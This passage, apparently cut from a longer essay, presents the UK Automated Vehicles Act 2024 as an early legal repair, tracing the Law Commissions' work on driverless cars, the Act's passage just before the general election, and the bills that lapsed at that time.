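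The Automated Vehicles Act is the best example of an early repair. The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland started work on driverless cars in 2018 and reported in 2022, and the Act followed in May 2024, before any company ran a driverless taxi service in Britain. The problem was easy to spot, because a driverless car obviously has no driver. The timing was also lucky. Parliament passed the Act four days before it broke up for a general election, while the Arbitration Bill and the Criminal Justice Bill, which carried other recommendations, did not pass in time, according to the UK government's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations*. The arbitration reforms became law the following year. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report on product liability in late 2027, and any bill will then need parliamentary time.
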